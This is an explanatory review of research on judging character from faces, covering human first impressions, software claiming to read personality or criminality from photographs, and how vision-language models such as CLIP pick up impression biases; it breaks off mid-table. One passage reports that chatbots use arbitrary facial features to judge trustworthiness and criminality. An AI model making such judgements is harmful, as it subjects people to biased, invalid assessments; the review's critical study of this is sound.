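# Bias amplification when AI systems judge character from faces in hiring, security screening and social robots

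## What are first impressions from faces, and what do they influence?

A facial trait impression is a judgement of a stranger's character, such as trustworthiness or competence, made from the face alone. People form these impressions in a fraction of a second and often act on them, even though faces are a poor guide to character. When an AI system makes the same kind of judgement from an image, it is called a facial trait inference. AI models learn from pictures, text and ratings that people produced, so they can pick up human impressions, and employers, security agencies or robot makers may then use those models. The main worry is bias amplification, which occurs when a model's judgements, or their effects, are more skewed than the human judgements or data they derive from. Detecting it requires comparing models with people, whose first impressions psychologists have studied for about a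 century.

*The functional basis of face evaluation* (Oosterhof and Todorov, 2008) traces the belief that faces reveal character back to ancient Greece, Rome and China. The belief peaked in the nineteenth century as physiognomy, the supposed art of reading personality from facial features. Cesare Lombroso, the founder of criminal anthropology, held that each type of crime had its own type of face, and testified to that effect at several criminal trials. Scientists have since largely discarded physiognomy. But according to *Social Attributions from Faces*, a review by Todorov, Olivola and colleagues (2015), its practitioners were right that faces influence people every day, whether or not people notice.

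### Character, identity and emotion

Trait impressions are easy to confuse with face recognition and emotion recognition. Face recognition identifies a person, and emotion recognition concerns what the person feels at the moment. A trait impression is about what the person is like in general. It is much harder to check, because a passport can confirm identity and people can at least report their own feelings, but nothing comparable can establish whether a stranger is trustworthy.

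Recognising a face and evaluating it are also separate abilities. *Evaluating Faces on Trustworthiness* (Todorov, 2008) cites studies of people with developmental prosopagnosia (lifelong face blindness), who can be unable to recognise faces but still able to judge their trustworthiness.

Judgments of character overlap with judgments of emotion. Smiling faces look more trustworthy and angry faces more dominant, and the same is true of faces at rest that resemble those expressions. The psychologist Paul Secord suggested in 1958 that people mistake a passing state for a lasting quality, for example by assuming that someone who smiles in a photograph is a nice person. Sutherland and Young (2022), in *Understanding trait impressions from faces*, list lighting, camera angle, hairstyle and glasses among the cues outside the face that also change impressions.

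### Speed and structure

Willis and Todorov (2006), in *First impressions*, tested how little time people need to form an impression of a face. They ran five experiments, one each for attractiveness, likeability, trustworthiness, competence and aggressiveness, and showed participants unfamiliar faces for 100, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds. Judgements after 100 milliseconds correlated highly with those made without a time limit. Extra time mostly made people more confident in their judgements. Later experiments found a minimum exposure of about 34 milliseconds, and Todorov and colleagues report that impressions stop changing after 200 milliseconds.

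People have thousands of words for describing a stranger's character, but their ratings on different traits tend to rise and fall together. To find what these ratings have in common, Oosterhof and Todorov asked 55 participants to describe faces in their own words and identified the 14 most common traits. Another 327 participants rated emotionally neutral faces on those traits and on dominance. The researchers dropped two traits on which raters barely agreed, averaged the remaining ratings for each face, and applied principal components analysis, a method that replaces many correlated measures with a few uncorrelated ones.

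Two components explained most of the variance in the average ratings. The first accounted for 63.3%. All the positive traits loaded on it in one direction and all the negative traits in the other, so the researchers called it valence, a general sense of good or bad. The second accounted for 18.3% and reflected dominance, aggressiveness and confidence. When the researchers repeated the analysis without the trustworthiness and dominance ratings, trustworthiness still correlated at 0.92 with the first component, and dominance at 0.87 with the second. This is why so many later studies, including tests of whether AI models reproduce the two dimensions, measure only trustworthiness and dominance.

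"Trustworthy" in this literature usually means something like "looks well-meaning". Sutherland and Young point out that when another team told its participants that the word meant reliably honest and truthful, the ratings no longer related strongly to that team's first dimension.

Oosterhof and Todorov also built a computer model of face shape to see which features drive the ratings. They generated 300 random neutral faces, collected ratings, and worked out which changes in shape raised or lowered each judgement most. When they exaggerated those changes, extremely untrustworthy faces looked angry and extremely trustworthy ones looked happy. On the other dimension, faces went from feminine and baby-faced to masculine and mature. The researchers concluded that people overgeneralise by applying cues that help to tell a friend from an attacker, or a strong opponent from a weak one, to faces that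 give no such information.

Over and Cook favour a different explanation, trait inference mapping, which holds that people learn links between looks and character during their lives, often from storybooks, film, art and propaganda. This learning can be quick. In *Spontaneous first impressions emerge from brief training*, participants learned to associate the look of invented objects called Greebles with being trustworthy or untrustworthy. They then saw Greebles for 100 milliseconds each and rated even unfamiliar ones in line with the training. The experiment shows that learning can produce such impressions, but not how much of the response to real faces is learned this way.

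Whether two dimensions are enough to describe first impressions depends on the statistical method and the traits studied. Jones and colleagues (2021), in *To which world regions does the valence-dominance model of social perception apply?*, repeated the study with 11,570 participants in 41 countries, grouped into 11 world regions. With the original statistical method, the model held up well, with Eastern Europe as a partial exception. With a method that allows the dimensions to correlate, it generalised much less, and every region needed more than two dimensions. Lin, Keles and Adolphs (2021), in *Four dimensions characterize attributions from faces*, used 100 trait words where earlier studies had used 12 to 18, and found four dimensions: warmth, competence, femininity and youth. Valence, or something close to it, appears nearly everywhere, but the second dimension is less stable, appearing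 as dominance in some studies and as competence in others.

### The attractiveness halo

The attractiveness halo is the tendency to credit attractive people with unrelated good qualities. It appears in the structure just described, where "attractive" and "responsible" fall on the same side of the first component. Todorov and colleagues note that people also associate good looks with competence and intelligence. A computer-generated face that looks more trustworthy normally looks more attractive as well, but researchers can produce faces that look more trustworthy and less attractive by subtracting attractiveness from the model of trustworthiness.

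The link between attractiveness and perceived trustworthiness is stronger for some faces than others. In *The Nonlinear and Gender-Related Relationships of Face Attractiveness and Typicality*, judgements depended on attractiveness mainly among faces that already looked trustworthy. For neutral and untrustworthy-looking faces, they depended more on how typical the face was. Influence also runs in the other direction, since people find a face more attractive when they think its owner has the traits they want in a partner.

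Information about a person can considerably reduce the halo effect of attractiveness. In *A beautiful face is good when we're judged by others*, participants judged people about whom they had positive, negative or neutral information. Their judgments depended mainly on that information, and attractiveness made no significant difference. However, participants responded faster when a beautiful face was paired with good information or an unattractive face with bad information. A recruiter who glances at a profile photograph before reading anything has no such information, so attractiveness probably influences their judgment more.

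### How far do people agree?

Studies of first impressions often report very high agreement, but the usual statistic flatters it. Cronbach's alpha began as a measure of a test's reliability, and it rises with the number of items in the test. Researchers who study faces treat each rater as an item. If the ratings of *k* raters correlate with each other at *r* on average, the standardised form of alpha is

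α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If the average correlation between raters is only 0.10, the average ratings from 80 raters still have a reliability of 8 / 8.9, or about 0.90. This means that another group of 80 would produce similar averages, though a reader may well assume it means that the raters nearly all agreed.

Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, used measures that avoid this problem. For each trait, ten students rated the same 200 photographs twice, which let the researchers separate stable personal taste from inconsistency. They calculated the shared part of the ratings in two ways. The first is the square of the average correlation between two raters, which indicates how well one person's scores predict another's. The second comes from the "beholder index" and covers only the part of the ratings that is stable when the same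 person repeats them. The results for unfamiliar faces were as follows.

| Trait | Shared, from correlation between raters | Shared, from beholder index |
|---|---|---|
| Masculinity or femininity | 62% | 79% |
| Age | 58% | 82% |
| Attractiveness | 37% | 69% |
| Trustworthiness | 21% | 59% |
| Dominance | 14% | 45% |
| Resemblance to the rater's own parent | 1% | 18% |

The gap between the columns is large, and there is no agreed way to choose between them. But the traits fall in nearly the same order in both, with people agreeing much more on what they can see than on what they infer. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the raters were a small group, almost all of them young white women at one British university.

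Hehman, Sutherland and colleagues (2017), in *The Unique Contributions of Perceiver and Target Characteristics in Person Perception*, analysed about 700,000 ratings by about 7,000 people and found that the perceiver influences inferences about character more than judgements of appearance. *Toward a comprehensive model of face impressions* summarises that work, reporting that differences between faces explained 15% to 25% of the variance in any given impression. Some of the remaining variance comes from raters who score everybody high or low, and some from personal taste. Lavan and Sutherland (2024), in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, found that personal taste mattered about as much as shared taste when people inferred traits such as trustworthiness from voices. They found a similar pattern for faces when they closely matched the voice and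 face materials.

Fiala and colleagues, in *Self-reported social media use does not affect cross-cultural consensus in first impressions*, report that average ratings of faces agree very well across cultures on attractiveness and trustworthiness, but less on dominance.

This complicates comparisons between AI and people, because the human baseline (people's result on the same faces and task) is normally an average. The 63.3% and 18.3% above also describe averages. A model that reproduces the average rating perfectly gives ratings that many individual raters would dispute.

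### What do impressions influence?

Raters can agree on an impression even if it does not change what anyone does. Evidence on whether impressions affect behavior comes partly from real decisions, where researchers can only look for correlations, and partly from experiments that change only the face.

Elections are the best-known case. Todorov and colleagues review many studies in which candidates with more competent-looking faces won larger vote shares and more races. Those results are correlational, and stronger candidates may have better photographs. But experimenters have also altered images of candidates' faces and found that voting preferences changed. One study, though, found the effect only among voters who knew little about politics and watched a lot of television.

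The same review describes American research on sentencing records, which found that defendants whose features looked more stereotypically Black received harsher sentences and were more likely to be sentenced to death, even after researchers controlled for the defendants' actual ethnicity. This evidence is also correlational. In experiments that paired photographs with written case evidence, participants returned more guilty verdicts against untrustworthy-looking defendants, even on weaker evidence. The participants were not real jurors, so the experiments show that faces can sway a verdict but not how often this happens in court.

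The clearest demonstration comes from Rezlescu and colleagues, who had participants play online investment games with partners they believed were real people. Each partner was represented by a computer-generated face from the model of trustworthiness, so the experimenters knew exactly how the faces differed. Participants invested more with partners who looked trustworthy. The effect was smaller but persisted when participants could see how those partners had behaved in the past, which was the only useful information in the game.

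The evidence for hiring is thinner in these reviews. *Forming impressions of facial attractiveness is mandatory* (Ritchie, Palermo and Rhodes, 2017) cites work in which attractiveness ratings predicted employment decisions, and *Decoding the language of first impressions* lists hiring among the affected outcomes. The evidence on chief executives is more detailed. Those who look competent earn more and run more profitable companies, but the companies were already profitable when they hired them. Todorov and colleagues report that, once researchers account for past profits, competent-looking executives perform no better than others.

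Such mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time. As Todorov remarks in a piece by the Chicago Booth business school, an employer who rejects someone on a first impression never sees how that person would have worked out.

### Are the impressions accurate?

Todorov and colleagues conclude that researchers have greatly overstated the accuracy of judgements from faces. For example, when shown photographs of two rival American candidates, the average participant picked out the Republican 56% of the time, reliably better than chance. But Republican candidates are more often male, white and older. When the analysis covered only rivals of the same sex and ethnicity who were less than 25 years apart in age, accuracy fell to 50.7%. Simple rules that used only sex, ethnicity and age were clearly more accurate than the participants.

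Seeing a face can make people less accurate at judging someone's characteristics. In one study, participants who saw photographs generally did worse than participants who relied only on their knowledge of how common each characteristic was. In another, some participants knew that 90% of the politicians they would see belonged to one party. They could have scored 90% by naming that party every time, but they scored far lower. People's confidence in their judgments was also almost unrelated to their accuracy.

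Ritchie and colleagues are more positive, stating that people can accurately judge personality traits and health from face images. *Blinded by Beauty* cites evidence that people can detect extroversion after 50 milliseconds, estimate physical strength, and recognize narcissism and psychopathy from composite portraits. But it also notes that such accuracy may be only slightly above chance. This resolves much of the dispute, because an effect can be real and interest psychologists while being far too small to justify a decision about any one person. Sutherland and Young conclude that there is "at best only limited accuracy", which seems fair. Where a correlation exists, it might also have a social cause, because people who look threatening may meet more hostility and become more hostile in return.

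First impressions also depend on which photograph of a person is shown. In a study that Todorov and colleagues describe, British participants rated the attractiveness of 20 Dutch celebrities they did not know, using 20 pictures of each. Ratings varied about as much between pictures of one person as between different people, so for any two celebrities, some pair of pictures reversed which one was preferred. The choice of pictures can therefore make judgments look accurate when they are not. Some studies of "criminal" faces compared mug shots with photographs of students on campus, or America's Most Wanted with winners of the Nobel Peace Prize. Participants told the groups apart better than chance, but they may have been responding to the kind of photograph. Software said to read personality from faces can rely on the same differences between photographs.

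## Can software read personality or criminality from a face?

A score computed from a photograph can predict a person's pay for reasons that have little to do with personality. Defenders of facial trait inference can still answer the charge of bias by arguing that a score that predicts something real, such as pay, is information, much like an exam result. The strongest evidence for their position is in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, where Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) used software to estimate the personalities of 96,000 business-school graduates from LinkedIn photographs. The estimates predicted the graduates' schools, pay and career moves.

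### How the software estimates personality

*Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (Kachur, Osin and colleagues, 2020) describes the software, which was built by a team from two companies and two Russian universities. The Big Five are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and low mood). The team asked 12,447 volunteers to fill in a personality questionnaire and upload photographs of themselves, 31,367 in all. One neural network reduced each face to 128 numbers, and a second learned to predict the questionnaire scores from those numbers. The second network was therefore trained on people's descriptions of themselves, not directly on strangers' impressions of them.

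The team then compared predictions with questionnaire scores for 1,245 people in a separate test set. The correlations were as follows.

| Trait | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.360 | 0.335 |
| Agreeableness | 0.214 | 0.238 |
| Neuroticism | 0.210 | 0.284 |
| Extraversion | 0.187 | 0.266 |
| Openness | 0.189 | 0.137 |

The average is 0.243. Squaring it gives about 0.06, so the predictions account for roughly 6% of the variation in how people describe themselves. Another way to read a correlation *r* is to ask how often it would put two randomly chosen people in the right order on a trait. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the probability is

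*P* = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

For a correlation of 0.243, this gives 58%, the figure Kachur and colleagues report, compared with 50% for guessing. Even for conscientiousness in men, it gives only 62%.

According to The Week's *AI can make personality judgments based on our photographs* (2020), this is still better than the average person does after meeting a stranger. Kachur and colleagues, however, call the correlations modest and write that such software "can hardly replace traditional personality measures".

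The researchers also say that they cannot attribute all of the signal to the shape of the face. They tried to use only neutral or nearly neutral faces, and The NESS (2020), a blog, notes that they had to remove pictures of cats. But people choose their own photographs, and their choice of lighting, hairstyle, head angle and camera may reflect personality too. The predicted traits also correlated with each other more strongly than the questionnaire traits did, and the researchers suggest differences in picture quality as one possible reason.

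### What the scores predicted

Guenzel and colleagues used an updated version of this software, which its developers had trained on a larger sample of 128,453 people. They call its five scores the "Photo Big 5". The detailed results are in a March 2025 draft of their study (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025). They started with the LinkedIn records of 235,930 people who graduated from one of the top 110 American MBA programmes between 2000 and 2023. After dropping people who had no usable photograph or whose first job was abroad, they had 70,593 men and 26,316 women.

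For each outcome, the researchers ran separate regressions on the five personality scores for men and women. They used the results to combine each person's scores into a single number, then compared the top fifth of people with the bottom fifth. They call the top fifth's personalities "desirable", meaning the mix of scores that went with higher pay, or a better school, in this sample. The desirable mix depends on the outcome. Extraversion, for example, went with higher pay but also with lower-ranked schools and shorter stays in a job.

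Men in the top fifth earned 8.4% more in their first job after the MBA than men in the bottom fifth, and for women the difference was 11.8%. Part of this gap came from other differences between the groups, so the researchers controlled for race, age, attractiveness (as estimated by other software), features of the photograph and the school attended. The remaining gaps appear below beside some benchmarks.

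| First job after the MBA | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Pay gap between top and bottom fifth of photo scores | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| Pay gap between White and Black graduates | 3.5% | 7.3% |
| Pay gap between White and Asian graduates | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| Rise in school ranking that goes with the same pay gap as the photo scores | 9 places | 12 places |

For men, the photo scores and attractiveness have nearly equal effects on pay when both are measured per standard deviation. Guenzel and colleagues write that the photo scores matter substantially more, but they compare a 4.3% pay gap between the top and bottom fifths of scores with the 1.4% more pay that went with an increase of one standard deviation in attractiveness. The top and bottom fifths of a normal distribution are on average about 2.8 standard deviations apart, so the 4.3% gap is about 1.5% per standard deviation.

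The scores also predicted later careers. Over the next five years, pay grew by 2.2% more for men in the top fifth and 2.4% more for women in the top fifth. Men whose mix of scores went with longer tenure stayed in their first job 20% longer than men at the other end, and for women the difference was 37%. Among people in the same occupation, the gap in starting pay fell to 2.8% for men and 4.2% for women. The 2026 version adds that people tend to enter occupations that value their estimated traits, and earn more when the two match. The scores still leave nearly all of the variation in careers unexplained, as do conventional predictors such as grades.

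The study also relies on estimated salaries, because LinkedIn does not publish them. The data supplier, Revelio Labs, bases its estimates on job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. The scores therefore predict what kind of job a person gets, but they cannot be used to tell whether that person earns more than a colleague in the same position.

### Why might a face predict a career?

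Guenzel and colleagues propose three mechanisms that could link faces to personality, but test none of them. Genes influence both the face and personality, and heritability studies attribute 30% to 60% of the differences in Big Five traits to genes. Hormones, before and after birth, may also affect both. People may also grow into the personality that others see in them. Baby-faced people, for instance, may become more agreeable because others expect them to be. Kachur and colleagues suggest a fourth mechanism, in which habitual expressions leave wrinkles and shape the facial muscles.

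The biological part of this case is weaker than the list of supporting studies suggests. Both papers cite research linking the ratio of a face's width to its height with aggression or risk-taking. Some researchers have argued that a wide face evolved in men as a signal of strength. But Petrova (2026), in *A popular facial metric for predicting male aggression fails a major test*, reports on an analysis of nearly 2,000 faces that found hardly any difference in the ratio between men and women. This undermines the evolutionary argument, although the analysis does not directly test whether the ratio is related to behaviour.

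The most obvious alternative is that the software responds to grooming and the quality of the photograph. A graduate from a wealthy family may have a better haircut, better teeth and a professional portrait, and may also get a better job. Guenzel and colleagues partly address this by controlling for smiling, glasses, blur and signs of digital editing. For 273 people, they also scored a second picture from an MBA photo directory, taken on average eight years earlier, and the two scores agreed fairly well. This makes it unlikely that the scores depend mainly on one day's lighting. But people can keep the same style, weight and social position for eight years, and the controls do not include grooming or family background.

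Another objection, made in Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again*, is that none of the graduates took a personality test, so nobody checked whether their scores were right. The researchers rely on the earlier validation. They compare its correlations with the 0.30 to 0.41 found between people's descriptions of themselves and descriptions of them by colleagues and other peers. Of the five traits, only conscientiousness reaches that range.

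The men's scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness are also related in an unexpected way. In the questionnaires that Kachur and colleagues collected, agreeable men tended to be conscientious (a correlation of 0.41), and the software's predictions showed the same pattern (0.55). Among the MBA graduates, the photo scores for the two traits were positively correlated for women, as expected, but negatively correlated for men (−0.30). The software update or the unusual population might explain the reversal, but until someone gives such graduates a personality test, it is hard to be confident that the men's scores measure the traits they are named after.

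Guenzel and colleagues also point out that their results resemble those of older questionnaire studies. In both, conscientiousness correlates with success in education, and conscientiousness and extraversion correlate with success at work. This is probably their best evidence that the scores reflect personality to some extent. The comparison is loose, however, because they compare only the signs and relative sizes of five effects, and the results for agreeableness do not match.

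### When a model is accurate because employers discriminate

If employers prefer certain faces, the photo scores would predict careers even if they contained no information about personality.

In an imaginary labour market, half of the workers have a look that employers favour and half do not. The two groups are equally productive, with half of each producing $90,000 a year and half producing $110,000. Employers pay workers what they produce, plus $5,000 if they have the favoured look and minus $5,000 if they do not. A model then learns to predict pay from faces.

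| Worker | Output | Actual pay | Pay predicted from the face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured look, lower output | 90 | 95 | 105 |
| Favoured look, higher output | 110 | 115 | 105 |
| Other look, lower output | 90 | 85 | 95 |
| Other look, higher output | 110 | 105 | 95 |

The model has no information about who produces more, so its best possible prediction is the average pay for each look. These predictions have a correlation of 0.45 with actual pay and zero with output. They would be equally accurate at predicting pay for new workers in the same market.

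Now an employer interviews only applicants whose predicted pay is above 100. Everyone with the favoured look gets an interview and nobody with the other look does, not even the half who would produce 110. This can happen without anyone at the company being prejudiced, because the model learned the preference from the pay that other employers set. If many companies screen this way, people with the other look will end up in worse jobs, and a new model trained on the resulting data will look accurate again.

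Predictive accuracy therefore cannot show whether a score reflects information or bias. The information in the example's model is about what employers did. Real employers seem to reward looks for their own sake in some cases, as with the higher pay of competent-looking chief executives.

Guenzel and colleagues control for race and attractiveness, as far as software can estimate them. Employers may also favour people who look competent, trustworthy or outgoing, but the study does not control for those impressions. The researchers state that how others perceive a person's personality is a separate question outside the scope of their paper.

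Their other checks do not separate the two explanations either. In records from several leading business schools, the photo scores correlated only weakly with grades and admission-test results, and controlling for these barely changed the link with pay. The scores are therefore probably not a disguised measure of academic ability, but a preference for certain faces would also have little to do with grades. The finding about matching occupations is just as ambiguous, because outgoing people may do well in sales, or sales managers may hire people who look outgoing.

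To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to measure personality directly, and to measure job performance without relying on anyone who has seen the worker's face. That rules out pay, promotion and managers' ratings.

Guenzel and colleagues do not recommend their method for hiring, even though they believe that it captures personality. They describe it as statistical discrimination "in its most fundamental form", which means judging individuals by the average of people who resemble them. Even if an employer adjusted an algorithm to select equal shares of each race and sex, they write, it would still reject some white men, for example, because of the faces they were born with. They add that people would have less reason to work on their personalities if the improvement did not show in a photograph. In an article by Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, they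 warn that employers who relied on faces could reinforce existing biases. According to *Study suggests AI can infer career trajectory from a single photo*, they published anyway because companies may adopt the technology whether or not academics study it.

### Claims to detect criminality

In November 2016, the computer scientists Wu and Zhang reported in *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images* that software could tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55, of whom they classed 730 as criminals. Their best model, a neural network, was right 89.5% of the time, while calling every man a non-criminal would have been right 61% of the time. They argued that a computer has no prejudices or bad moods, so its success was evidence that the faces of criminals and non-criminals really do differ. They later attached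 a reply to their critics, *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016).

The main flaw is that the photographs of criminals and non-criminals came from different sources. Police provided the images of criminals, including 330 from published notices about wanted suspects. The images of non-criminals came from the internet, and the researchers later explained that organisations such as law firms and estate agents had taken most of them for their websites. Any consistent difference between police photographs and company website photographs would therefore have helped the model tell the two groups apart.

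Critics suggested that the non-criminals were smiling slightly in their photographs. Two of the three facial measurements that best separated the groups were the curve of the upper lip and the angle between the nose and the corners of the mouth. A slight smile flattens the lip and widens the mouth, which would move both measurements in the direction found for non-criminals. Wu and Zhang replied that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles, only somewhat more relaxed faces. But the occasion of the photograph may also affect how relaxed people look.

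Their other replies vary in strength. They had cropped the images to the face, which answers the complaint that more of the non-criminals wore white collars. They had also added visual noise to hide traces of particular cameras, and their best model still scored 77%. To check that the models had not merely memorised a small dataset, they assigned the labels at random, and accuracy fell to 48%. This test does not answer the main objection, because random labels also break the link between the label and the source of the photograph.

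Wu and Zhang conceded that they had no data on the men's social and economic status, and expected accuracy to fall if they could control for it. They also called it "a serious oversight" to have treated convictions as the truth about who is a criminal. The pay example had the same problem. If defendants' looks sway real courts as they sway participants in experiments, a model trained on convictions could learn what judges and juries dislike in a face.

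They also opposed any practical use of the model and gave a calculation to show why. They put the crime rate in China at 0.36%, the model's detection rate for criminals at 89%, and its false-positive rate for innocent men at 7%. Among 10,000 men, 36 would be criminals, and the model would flag 32 of them along with about 697 of the 9,964 innocent men. A flagged man would therefore have a 4.4% chance of being a criminal, even if the reported accuracy were genuine.

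Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, showed how easily differences between picture sources can produce high accuracy. They trained a simple classifier to separate police mugshots from a standard collection of other face photographs, and it was right 95.9% of the time. When they gave it 689 pictures from a third collection, whose subjects they expected to have few or no convictions, it labelled 63% of them criminal. A later paper by other researchers, which had reported 97% accuracy, had the same flaw. All of its "criminals" came from scanned prints of mugshots, and its "non-criminals" from photographs of live people. While Bowyer and colleagues' article was under review, one of the later paper's authors told them that he or she and the other authors had agreed to retract it.

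Bowyer and colleagues also argue that better data would not make it possible to detect criminality from a face. A developer might have photographs of one man taken before he first thinks of a crime, after he plans it, after he commits it and after his release from prison. The developer has to decide which of these show a criminal face, but neither planning a crime nor being convicted changes a face in a distinctive way. Laws also differ between places and change over time, so the same act can make someone a criminal in one American state but not in another. For anyone still unconvinced, Bowyer and colleagues propose fairer tests, such as using pairs of identical twins in which only one twin has a criminal record.

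### Is this physiognomy again?

Critics of all these projects compare them to physiognomy. Wu and Zhang used the word themselves, to translate a Chinese folk term, and later regretted it. In a different kind of study, Safra and colleagues used an algorithm to rate how trustworthy people looked in portraits painted between 1500 and 2000. The ratings rose over time, and they took this as evidence that people had come to trust each other more. In *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy*, Guest (2022) argues that the analysis has serious confounds and that the algorithm has troubling parallels with physiognomy.

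The comparison with physiognomy fits the criminality studies well, since they offered no sound evidence that the software had detected anything about character. It fits the personality software less well, because Kachur and colleagues checked their predictions against questionnaires and found a small but real correlation, which is more than the old physiognomists could show. The personality software resembles physiognomy mostly in how people may use it. They may treat a score as a fact about one person, even though the software is right 58% of the time when it compares two people.

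General-purpose chatbots now make similar judgements, though they weren't built to. *Popular AI models use arbitrary facial features to predict criminality* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they rely on arbitrary facial features to judge whether a person is trustworthy, competent or likely to commit a crime.

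## How do AI models learn human impressions of faces?

Researchers have for years deliberately built models of first impressions by training them on strangers' ratings of face photographs. Kachur and colleagues trained their personality software on questionnaires instead. Vision-language models, which take images and text together and include chatbots that accept pictures, can pick up human impressions without anyone intending it, because they learn from pictures on the web and the words that accompany them.

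### Training on people's ratings

Like the personality software, a model of first impressions usually turns the face into a list of numbers and then predicts a rating from them.

In *Deep models of superficial face judgments* (2022), Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues applied this method to about a million ratings. They made 1,004 realistic faces with StyleGAN2, an image generator that builds each face from 512 numbers, and used those numbers to describe each face. Online participants rated the faces on 34 attributes, from age and hair colour to trustworthiness. Each participant rated 100 faces on one attribute per session, and at least 30 people rated each face on each attribute.

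For each attribute, the researchers averaged the ratings of each face and fitted the formula

*y* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₅₁₂*z*₅₁₂

Here *y* is a face's average rating, the *z*s are its 512 numbers, and the *w*s are weights that the computer chooses to make its predictions close to the ratings. With so many weights and only about 1,000 faces, a formula can fit the data by chance. The researchers therefore penalised large weights and tested each formula on faces they hadn't used to fit it. For most attributes, the formula explained 50% to 80% of the variation in average ratings. No model could reach 100%, because a second group of raters would have given somewhat different averages.

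The formula can also be used to alter faces. Adding a multiple of the trustworthiness weights to a face's numbers and regenerating the image gives a similar face that should look more trustworthy. The researchers tested this in 20 experiments with about 1,000 new participants, covering ten attributes and both artificial and real faces. Ratings moved in the intended direction in every experiment except the one on how familiar real faces looked. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that changing what the model measures changes people's impressions.

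The raters were mostly White Americans, and the generator produced too few Black faces. The choice of faces also affects what a model can learn. In these ratings, looking smart had almost no correlation with looking attractive (0.01), although earlier studies had found a strong one. This was partly because the set included children. A model trained on these average ratings would learn almost no tendency to judge attractive people as smarter, while one trained on photographs of adults might learn a strong one.

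Models of this kind can appear far more accurate than they are. In 2021, researchers took 128 numbers per face from FaceNet, a widely used face-recognition network, and trained a second model to predict six impressions from them. Most of their images came from Todorov's group, which had used its computer model of face shape to alter 75 faces in fixed steps so that they looked more or less trustworthy, competent and so on. On these images, the predictions correlated with the labels at about 0.99. But the labels recorded how far the group had altered each face, not how people had rated that image, so the model had mostly learned to measure the alteration. When the researchers trained it on the altered faces and tested it on 300 unaltered computer-generated faces that people had rated, the average correlation was 0.32.

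They then tested the model on photographs of American politicians. Its competence scores had no significant correlation with people's competence ratings. The model scored the winner higher in 45.7% of governors' races and 67.9% of Senate races, and neither figure differed reliably from chance. In earlier research, people making quick judgements had picked the winner in 68.6% of governors' races and 72.4% of Senate races. The model's scores also had no significant correlation with vote shares, although the gap between two rivals' scores correlated weakly with the gap in their votes (0.21). The algorithm that Safra and colleagues used on painted portraits had learned from some of the same altered faces, and its trustworthiness scores correlated at only 0.22 with people's ratings of real faces.

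Keles, Lin and Adolphs (2021), in *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces*, had more success with a similar recognition network, perhaps because they trained on ratings of real photographs. They trained their models on 183 studio portraits of White adults and tested them on five other collections, with different raters and mostly different faces. Predictions based on the recognition network correlated with actual ratings at 0.55 on average, compared with 0.43 for predictions based on a network built to recognise objects and 0.38 for predictions based on 30 measurements such as nose width and eye size.

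Neither network was trained to judge character, so a list of numbers that identifies a face evidently also contains much of what people use to form impressions. The object network relied more on superficial features of the picture. When the researchers removed the colour or hair, or evened out the brightness, its correlations fell by 0.28 on average, compared with 0.05 for the recognition network.

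Keles and colleagues' main warning is that a model trained to predict one impression may track another. Their femininity model also predicted how aggressive, competent and criminal people thought the faces looked. Their trustworthiness model predicted ratings of "feminine" and "criminal" better than ratings of trustworthiness. A developer could therefore sell a "trustworthiness score" that mainly tracks how feminine a face looks. The researchers advise checking related judgements before deciding what a model has learned. They also stress that their models predict viewers' opinions, which are mostly invalid, and nothing about the people in the photographs.

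All these models predict average ratings, but *Face evaluation* argues that understanding complex judgements requires models of individual participants. Chicago Booth Review (2025) reports that Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov have built one. It uses a person's responses to create a picture of the face they imagine when thinking of, for example, someone trustworthy.

### Learning from captions

In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a vision-language model that learns to match pictures with their captions. It consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, and each produces a list of numbers of the same length. The similarity between an image **i** and a text **t** is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

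cos(**i**, **t**) = (**i** · **t**) / (|**i**| |**t**|)

Training starts from a batch of *N* images and their *N* captions. The computer works out the similarity of every image to every caption, and converts these similarities into the probability that each caption belongs to a given image. For image *k*, the probability of the right caption is

*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ₖⱼ/τ)

where *s*ₖⱼ is the similarity of image *k* to caption *j*, and τ controls how sharply the model separates good matches from bad ones. The computer adjusts both networks to raise this probability, does the same in the other direction for each caption, and moves on to the next batch. After hundreds of millions of pairs, the networks place images close to the words that usually accompany them.

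An AI model can learn to link faces with character traits even if nobody labels a face as trustworthy. For example, a bank's website might show smiling staff above the words "advisers you can trust", while a news site shows a tired, unshaven man above "fraud suspect". If such pairings are common in the training data, the model will associate smiling faces more closely with "trust" and unshaven ones more closely with "fraud".

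To find out whether this happens, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, tested 43 CLIP models on Peterson and colleagues' 1,004 faces. For each attribute they wrote two descriptions, such as "a photo of someone who is outgoing" and "a photo of someone who is shy". They avoided "not outgoing" because CLIP often ignores negation. A face's score was its similarity to the first description minus its similarity to the second:

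score = cos(**i**, **t**₊) − cos(**i**, **t**₋)

They then ranked the faces by this score and by average human rating, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

Twenty-seven of the models came from an earlier experiment that had varied network size, training set size and training length, which made it possible to compare the effects of these three factors. The average correlations for some of the attributes, by number of image-caption pairs in the training set, were as follows.

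| Attribute | 80 million pairs | 400 million pairs | 2.3 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Age | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Cute | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Attractive | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
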